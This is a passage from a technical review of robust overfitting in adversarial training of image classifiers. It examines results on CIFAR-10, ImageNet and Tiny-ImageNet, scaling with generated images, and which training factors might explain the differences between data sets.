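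This is consistent with the finding that wider networks are more robust. The width experiments kept the number of epochs fixed, so wider networks used more computation. When computation is fixed instead, a larger network trains on fewer images. A network can also be too small. The WRN-28-4, with 6 million parameters, had a higher final loss than the formula predicts when trained on large sets of good images. Bartoldson and colleagues left such runs out of the main fit, but including them barely changed the fitted values.

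A network that sees each generated image only once can still overfit to the generator by learning quirks that real photographs lack. The formula above fits poorly when data from the worst generator are included. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted a version in which poor image quality limits how much more data can help, and it matched the results for all seven generators. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% on the real test set, so the mismatch with real photographs is small for good generators.

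### The CIFAR-10 record and its predicted ceiling

With a larger compute budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, counting repeats. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy, the record at the time. Before the 2023 record, the best result without outside data on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such results, was 66.11%.

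In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call the 2023 recipe arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. They keep its 1, 20 or 50 million generated images and also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gain suggests that training on generated images alone does not give the classifier everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

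According to the fitted formula, ten times the computation alone would add only a little over 2 points to the record of 73.71%. A perfect generator, with an FID of zero, would add about 4 points at the same network size and number of images. With unlimited computation and perfect images, the loss would fall to 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats this estimate.

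The ceiling may come from the test itself, because some attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled class and others look like a different class. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. Assuming that they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling given by the formula, but the comparison rests on three people and on an extrapolation far beyond the experiments. Reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, several hundred million times the computation of the record run.

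### Computation without new images

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found a smaller return on computation. They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with either no generated images or 1 million, varying the network size, training loss, number of attack steps and training length. Among the best networks at each level of computation, AutoAttack accuracy grew in proportion to FLOPs to the power of 0.01. Ten times the computation thus multiplies accuracy by 1.023, raising 60% to about 61.4%.

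The two estimates are fairly close, and the obvious explanation for the lower one is that Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than 1 million generated images, so additional computation mostly went into larger networks, stronger attacks or more passes over the same data. They also report that robustness scaled much better with generated images than without them. With generated images, robust accuracy depended more on network size and less on the training loss and weight averaging, which both had a large effect without them.

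Their exponent is also uncertain. Using what they believed was the same recipe, they tried to reproduce an earlier result with 1 million generated images but reached 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the predicted gain from ten times the computation. They also stopped each run at its best checkpoint, so the results don't reveal whether accuracy declined afterwards.

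Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effects of data and training time in certified networks. The layers of these networks limit how much a change to the input can change the output, so a simple calculation can prove that no perturbation within the budget will flip a given prediction. Certified robust accuracy counts only images with such a proof, so it does not depend on the strength of an attack. The ℓ2 budget was 36/255, much smaller than the usual 128/255.

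In one study, networks trained on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 were given proportionally more epochs, so that every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. With the data fixed, training for more epochs improved accuracy at first, but it then levelled off without falling. The number of images therefore limited these networks more than training time did. Because these networks do not train on attacked images, the lack of a decline is weak evidence about whether accuracy would fall under adversarial training.

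Certified networks can also overfit. Without data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips), a network trained for 3,000 epochs achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for perturbations of size 1, but did much worse on the test set. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit 50,000 images. When Prach and Lampert added up to 1 million generated images, certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank because the networks stayed the same size.

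Prach and Lampert also offer a reason why robust classification needs so much data. Some useful patterns in CIFAR-10 are so faint that a small perturbation can erase them. After they removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy. A certified network reached 9%, no better than guessing. A robust network must rely on stronger patterns, which seem to take more examples to learn.

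### Could more data hurt?

In theory, more data can make an adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied a linear classifier for two classes with normally distributed features. In the simplest case there is one feature x with mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and a standard deviation of σ. The attacker can shift it by ε. Min and colleagues describe three regimes for the loss on clean test data:

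- **Weak attacks**, with ε well below μ. Every additional example lowers the loss.
- **Medium attacks**, with ε slightly below μ. The loss falls, rises and falls again as the data set grows, which is double descent in sample size. The rising stage gets longer without limit as ε approaches μ.
- **Strong attacks**, with ε at or above μ. Beyond some number of examples, each additional one raises the loss.

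The model is simple enough to check by hand. Write the label as y = ±1 and let the classifier's weight w lie between −W and W. The loss is −ywx, and the attack raises it by ε|w|. Training therefore maximizes wm − ε|w|, where m is the average of yx over the n training examples. The solution is w = W if m is above ε, w = −W if m is below −ε, and w = 0 in between. Since m is normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√n, the expected clean loss is

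$$L_n=-W\mu\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu+\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If ε is greater than μ, both probabilities approach zero as n grows. The classifier learns to ignore the feature, and its clean loss eventually rises to zero, as Min and colleagues state for strong attacks. If ε is less than μ, the first probability rises with each added example and the second decreases, so the loss only falls. The double descent in their medium regime therefore does not follow from the model as they define it. For ε close to μ, the formula gives a long stretch of very slow improvement instead.

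The harm from strong attacks also disappears when the test data are attacked, since the expected robust loss in this model falls as n grows for every ε. When the attack can overwhelm the feature, the best robust strategy is to ignore the feature, and more data helps the classifier learn to do so. The clean loss rises only because training optimizes for robustness.

In the 400-epoch CIFAR-10 runs of Wang, Pang and colleagues, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, final clean accuracy rose from 82.6% without generated images to 91.2% with 50 million. Final robust accuracy under PGD-40 also rose with each increase in the number of generated images, with no sign of double descent in sample size.

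## Whether robust overfitting occurs on ImageNet

The largest losses of robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues reported came from ImageNet, even though more images and a smaller perturbation budget each weaken the decline on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, about 24 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and researchers usually train on it with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255. The ImageNet losses come from only two runs, and instability could explain part of them. Later experiments found that longer training on ImageNet helps, but the clearest of them compares only the best checkpoint of each run, so it can't show whether robust accuracy fell late in training.

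### Two resumed runs

For their ImageNet experiments, Rice and colleagues continued training two adversarially trained ResNet-50s (50-layer networks with about 25 million parameters) that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019, one for each norm. They trained with PGD, and the ℓ∞ attack used five steps of size 0.9/255.

| Budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, last five epochs | Gap | Clean accuracy at the peak | Clean accuracy, last five epochs |
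|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% ± 8.87 | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% ± 14.32 |
| ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% ± 1.16 | 31.8 | 59.9% | 36.8% ± 6.80 |

*ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD, from Rice and colleagues. The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs.*

The released ℓ∞ network had 33.6% robust accuracy. With further training, this rose by 3.7 points before declining, so the released version had not yet reached its peak.

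The paper gives the ℓ2 budget as 76/255 in the tables, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the appendix, so the actual value is uncertain. The appendix describes the attack as seven steps of length 0.5. That suits a budget of 3, which takes six steps to reach, but makes little sense for the other two values, since a single step would cover all or nearly all of the budget. 76/255 is about 0.298, almost exactly a tenth of 3, so it may be the result of a misplaced decimal point.

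Spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size on ImageNet, an ℓ2 budget of 3 changes each value by about 2 levels out of 255. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 allows 2.3 levels by the same calculation, and the loss there was only 2.7 points. A harsher attack per pixel therefore can't explain why the ImageNet network lost 31.8 points.

The two networks had been trained differently beforehand, and for one of them the earlier training is largely unknown. According to logs from Engstrom and colleagues, the ℓ2 network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least 10 at 0.01. Rice and colleagues continued training at 0.01 and cut the rate to 0.001 at epoch 150. Robust accuracy hardly changed until that cut, then declined.

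No logs survived for the ℓ∞ network. Its checkpoint shows only that it had trained for at least one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, so training continued at that rate. Its accuracy gradually got worse without any further cut in the learning rate. The number of epochs it had completed when the decline began is unknown, so it can't be compared with the 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10.

### Overfitting or instability

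Rice and colleagues list ImageNet among the data sets where robust overfitting occurs. However, they report no robust training accuracy for it in their text or tables, and the test results alone fit more than one explanation.

The ℓ∞ result is very noisy. A standard deviation of 8.87 points over five epochs means the best and worst of those epochs differed by at least 16 points. For clean accuracy, the difference must have been at least 26 points. In the reference run on CIFAR-10, the corresponding standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.19 points. ImageNet networks are normally tested on 50,000 images, too many for sampling error to matter here, so the network must have been changing a lot between epochs, even at a learning rate of 0.001.

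With this much noise, the gap between the best and final checkpoints is weak evidence of robust overfitting. If 100 checkpoints varied independently around a constant average with a standard deviation of 8.87 points, the highest would be expected to lie about 22 points above that average, close to the observed gap of 22.8. The released network's accuracy is a better baseline because it was not the maximum of the resumed run. Robust accuracy fell by 19.1 points from that baseline. The average of the last five epochs is uncertain by about 4 points if the epochs are independent, so a real fall is likely, unless Engstrom and colleagues happened to release an unusually good checkpoint.

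Noise can't explain the ℓ2 result. Its final robust accuracy varied by only 1.16 points, and the fall was 27 times as large.

Rice and colleagues averaged the curves over ten epochs at a time, which makes them less informative. If a network switched between 35% and 5% robust accuracy, and the 5% epochs became more frequent, its smoothed curve would slope gently downwards, like that of a network that steadily overfits.

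The drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet suggests a more general failure. Clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points in the ℓ∞ run and 23.1 in the ℓ2 run, whereas it rose slightly during robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. A small fall would not be unusual, since the CIFAR-100 network with an ℓ2 budget lost 2.4 points. The only comparable fall in their main experiments on smaller data sets was in a TRADES run on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, where clean accuracy dropped by 18.2 points and robust accuracy by 4.6. That run may not have been well tuned, because they had found no published ℓ2 settings for TRADES and reused the attack settings from PGD training.

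The fall in clean accuracy accounts for only part of the robust loss, because both networks also became more fragile. At its best checkpoint, the ℓ∞ network withstood attacks on about 59% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. If this share had stayed constant, the drop in clean accuracy would have lowered robust accuracy by 8 points, not 22.8. For the ℓ2 network, the share fell from 62% to 14%, and the drop in clean accuracy accounts for about 14 of the 31.8 points lost.

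The timing of the ℓ2 decline suggests overfitting, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls after a cut in the learning rate. A purely numerical instability would be more likely to appear at a high learning rate than after a tenfold cut. However, the CIFAR-10 decline starts at a rate of 0.01 or above, whereas the ImageNet network was stable at 0.01. The decline could start later on ImageNet because the data set is larger. ResNet-50 has only about 20 parameters per training image, compared with roughly 700 for the WRN-28-10 in the reference run.

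Catastrophic overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the networks seem to have failed against the same multi-step attack used to train them.

The ℓ2 run is good evidence that continued adversarial training can ruin a robust ImageNet network, and moderate evidence that the cause is overfitting. The ℓ∞ run adds little evidence for either. Attacking a fixed sample of training images at the best and final checkpoints would settle the cause. If robust accuracy on those images rose between the checkpoints while test accuracy fell, the network overfitted, and if both fell, training broke down. Rice and colleagues published training logs with their code, so a new run may not be necessary.

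### From 50 epochs to 300

Later work on ImageNet uses different networks and training methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares vision transformers (ViT) with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. It also tests an isotropic ConvNeXt, which cuts the image into patches as a transformer does and keeps the same resolution throughout. For each design, it tries replacing the usual first step of cutting the image into patches with a convolutional stem, which consists of a few extra convolutions.

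They trained at 4/255 with a two-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with a short warm-up followed by a cosine learning rate schedule. For each network, they compared 50 epochs of adversarial training with 300.

| Network | 50 epochs | 300 epochs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5% | 48.6% | 2.1 |
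| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 47.5% | 49.5% | 2.0 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.5% | 44.2% | 5.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 42.1% | 45.9% | 3.8 |
| ViT-S | 39.2% | 44.0% | 4.8 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.0% | 48.1% | 4.1 |

*Robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, from Singh and colleagues. All runs used pretraining and heavy augmentation.*

All six networks improved. Each accuracy was measured on 5,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The gains for the two ConvNeXt-T networks are modest relative to that error, but six gains out of six are unlikely to be luck. Two larger networks with convolutional stems also improved when training went from 50 to 250 epochs, ViT-B from 52.6% to 54.7% and ConvNeXt-B from 54.4% to 56.1%.

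Singh and colleagues tested the most robust checkpoint of each run, which they chose with a one-step attack on 4,000 separate images. Their reported figures therefore do not show whether robust accuracy declined after that checkpoint.

The comparison is still evidence about overfitting, because too much training can lower the robust accuracy of even the best checkpoint, as Wang, Pang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 without generated images. The ImageNet runs show the opposite, even though they used each photograph 300 times, compared with 200 in the CIFAR-10 recipe.

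The way Singh and colleagues selected checkpoints gives weak evidence against a steep decline. For the medium and large networks, they replaced the one-step attack with a ten-step one because several checkpoints had nearly the same accuracy under the weaker attack. If accuracy had been falling rapidly, these checkpoints would probably have differed more. But they may have been close together in training, and a one-step attack can miss differences that a stronger attack would expose.

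### Pretraining, augmentation and weight averaging

Several other parts of this recipe could prevent or hide a decline. Adversarial training started from networks already trained to classify unaltered ImageNet images. In 50-epoch runs with random crops as the only augmentation, this pretraining raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points over random initialization. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k gave no consistent further gain.

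The heavy augmentation combined Mixup with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts; CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another; and random erasing, which blanks out a patch. At 50 epochs, this combination raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by about 5 points, but changed that of the ViT-S and isotropic networks by no more than 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, Mixup and Cutout had barely raised peak robust accuracy.

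ConvNeXt-T's gain from harder images suggests that it was already fitting its training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones. Harder images should not have helped if the model had been too small or too briefly trained to fit its training images. Fitting that does not carry over would be a robust generalization gap, which can exist without any fall in test accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also used a running average of the weights, which by itself had little or no effect on robustness. Two other forms of regularization also had little effect. Removing label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with a slightly less certain one, changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points, and cutting weight decay tenfold changed it by at most 0.3 points. These tests lasted 50 epochs, so they don't show what would happen without this regularization after 300.

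The evidence lacks a long training run with light augmentation. Singh and colleagues extended training to 300 epochs only after adding pretraining and heavy augmentation, and ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to train from random weights. Their gains therefore apply to the full training setup. A network trained for 300 epochs with only random cropping might behave quite differently.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal's *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2023) comes closer to that missing experiment. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the recipe uses 110 epochs with a one-step attack, a perturbation budget that grows at the start of training, strong weight decay, and only crops, flips and colour changes as augmentation. A ConvNeXt-T trained this way reached 44.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.1% for the ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs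 from random weights with crops alone. Training for more than 50 epochs with light augmentation can therefore give good results, but the two recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to the extra epochs. The 44.4% figure also doesn't show whether accuracy peaked earlier in the run.

### Short runs and recent recipes

Some ImageNet runs are too short to test for robust overfitting. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained on ImageNet for only 10 epochs to save time, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 and a five-step attack, and cut the learning rate at epochs 6 and 8. With their default recipe, which starts from pretrained weights and adds CutMix and Mixup, a ViT-B reached 28.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and a Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image at several scales, reached 37.9%. Four epochs at a reduced learning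 rate would leave little time for robust accuracy to decline, so a flat curve would not be evidence that robust overfitting is absent.

Mo and colleagues also concluded that longer training does not help vision transformers and may hurt them. Singh and colleagues dispute this, but the two groups' findings come from different data. Mo and colleagues tested training length on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten of its classes and roughly a hundredth of its images. With so few images, extra epochs could easily be useless or harmful even if they help on the full data set.

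The learning rate was cut at epochs 36 and 38 in the 40-epoch runs, and at epochs 75 and 78 in the 80-epoch runs. Doubling the length therefore added 39 epochs at the full rate and only one at a reduced rate. On CIFAR-10, the usual decline in robust accuracy takes dozens of epochs at a low rate, so this experiment is a weak test of whether the same decline occurs on ImageNet.

By 2026, 300 epochs had become an established training length for robust ImageNet networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four networks trained at 4/255 with three-step PGD. The three newer ones, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, a cosine schedule and strong augmentation, while a ResNet-101 trained on a shorter schedule with stochastic gradient descent. The study compares finished classifiers, so we can't tell from its accuracies how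 robustness changed during training.

The older approach is still in use. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses ℓ2-robust convolutional networks that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020, and applies the same settings to its additional ImageNet networks. Training lasts 90 epochs, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs. The last 30 epochs therefore run at 0.001, the rate at which the ℓ2 network of Rice and colleagues lost nearly all its robustness. Batch sizes may differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but testing these networks for the same decline would require only a strong attack and the checkpoints from epochs 60 to 90.

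### Tiny-ImageNet

Tiny-ImageNet lies between CIFAR and ImageNet in scale. It has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, and a network of the size used for CIFAR can fit them. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and both CIFAR data sets, using PGD-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Data set | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap | Gap as a share of the best | Clean accuracy, best → final |
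|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 | 12.5% | 82.67% → 84.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 | 20.3% | 57.33% → 57.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 | 10.5% | 47.72% → 47.62% |

*AutoAttack at 8/255, from Dong, Liu and Shang. The shares are calculated.*

In percentage points, robust accuracy declines less than a third as much on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference comes from the lower peak, which is only 17.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. As a share of the peak, the decline is nearly as large as on CIFAR-10, but only about half as large as on CIFAR-100.

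Dong, Liu and Shang also trained for different numbers of epochs, 160 on CIFAR and 80 on Tiny-ImageNet, with the first learning rate cut halfway through each run. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many images, so both runs had about 62,500 weight updates, half of them after the cut, but the Tiny-ImageNet network saw each image only half as often. Training it for 160 epochs might well have produced a larger decline, so the 1.8 points are better read as a result of this schedule than as a property of the data set.

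Unlike the ImageNet runs, those on Tiny-ImageNet look like ordinary robust overfitting. Their clean accuracy barely changed. Wang, Liu and Gao found that a ResNet-18's training error on Tiny-ImageNet approached zero while its robust test accuracy fell after the first learning rate cut. The ImageNet tables lack this evidence about the training images.

The treatment that reduces the decline on CIFAR also works on Tiny-ImageNet. When Dong, Liu and Shang replaced the copied labels with a robust network's calibrated predictions, the gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank to 0.12 points on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on Tiny-ImageNet, where the final checkpoint was 0.1 points more accurate than the one chosen as best. The best checkpoint's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet also rose from 17.2% to 18.3%.

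The Tiny-ImageNet results therefore show that robust overfitting can occur with 200 classes and on images larger than the 32 × 32 ones in CIFAR and SVHN. They are much weaker evidence about full ImageNet, because it has about 12 times as many training images and these runs used the larger budget of 8/255.

### What else changes with the data set

The usual CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs differ in at least eight ways. Researchers have varied most of these separately, but often on only one of the two datasets, or without comparing the best and final checkpoints.

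| Difference | CIFAR-10 reference run | ImageNet runs | Closest separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | Usually 4/255 | Many budgets on CIFAR-10, with best and final accuracy |
| Training images | 50,000 | Over 1.2 million | Generated images added to CIFAR-10, with best and final accuracy |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which also differ in images per class |
| Resolution | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | Ten-class subsets of ImageNet, which also differ from CIFAR-10 in number of images |
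| Epochs | 200 | 10 to 300 | 50 and 300 epochs on ImageNet, best checkpoints only |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | From crops alone to heavy mixing | Light and heavy augmentation on ImageNet, best checkpoints only |
| Initial weights | Random | Random or pretrained | Both on ImageNet, best checkpoints only |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 1 to 7 | One, two and three steps on ImageNet, best checkpoints only |

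A smaller perturbation budget alone could explain a milder decline in robustness on ImageNet, since Wei and colleagues found a milder decline on CIFAR-10 at budgets below 8/255. Training on ImageNet at 8/255 would remove this difference and is feasible. Singh and colleagues adapted a ConvNeXt-B to that budget with 25 extra epochs of training and reached 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained an XCiT-L transformer from scratch at the same budget for 110 epochs and reached 28.7%. These results show that networks can learn at 8/255, but not whether their robustness later declines.

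ImageNet's large number of classes is unlikely to prevent robust overfitting. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but the same number and size of images. Dong, Liu and Shang trained on both with the same schedule and perturbation budget, and the network lost a larger share of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The larger loss could be due to the number of classes or to having only 500 images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet falls between the two, with about 1,200 images per class.

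The amount of data is the most plausible reason to expect a smaller decline on ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 experiments did not test a large data set with many repeats of each image. The decline vanished with 500,000 or more generated images, and ImageNet has more than twice that many real ones. However, those experiments fixed the total number of image presentations, so a larger set also meant fewer repeats, about 28 per generated image at 500,000. A 300-epoch run on ImageNet repeats every photograph 300 times. With about that many repeats of only 50,000 generated images, the decline was nearly 7 points. It is unclear whether the size of the set or the number of repeats matters more.

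Training the same ResNet-50 on random subsets of ImageNet could separate the two. The runs could use 50,000, 200,000 and all 1.2 million images, with the same classes, resolution, perturbation budget and light augmentation. Each subset would need one run with the same number of epochs as the full set and another with the same number of weight updates. Comparing AutoAttack accuracy at the best and final checkpoints would show whether the decline weakens with more data. Also measuring robust accuracy on a fixed sample of training images would show whether the decline is overfitting.
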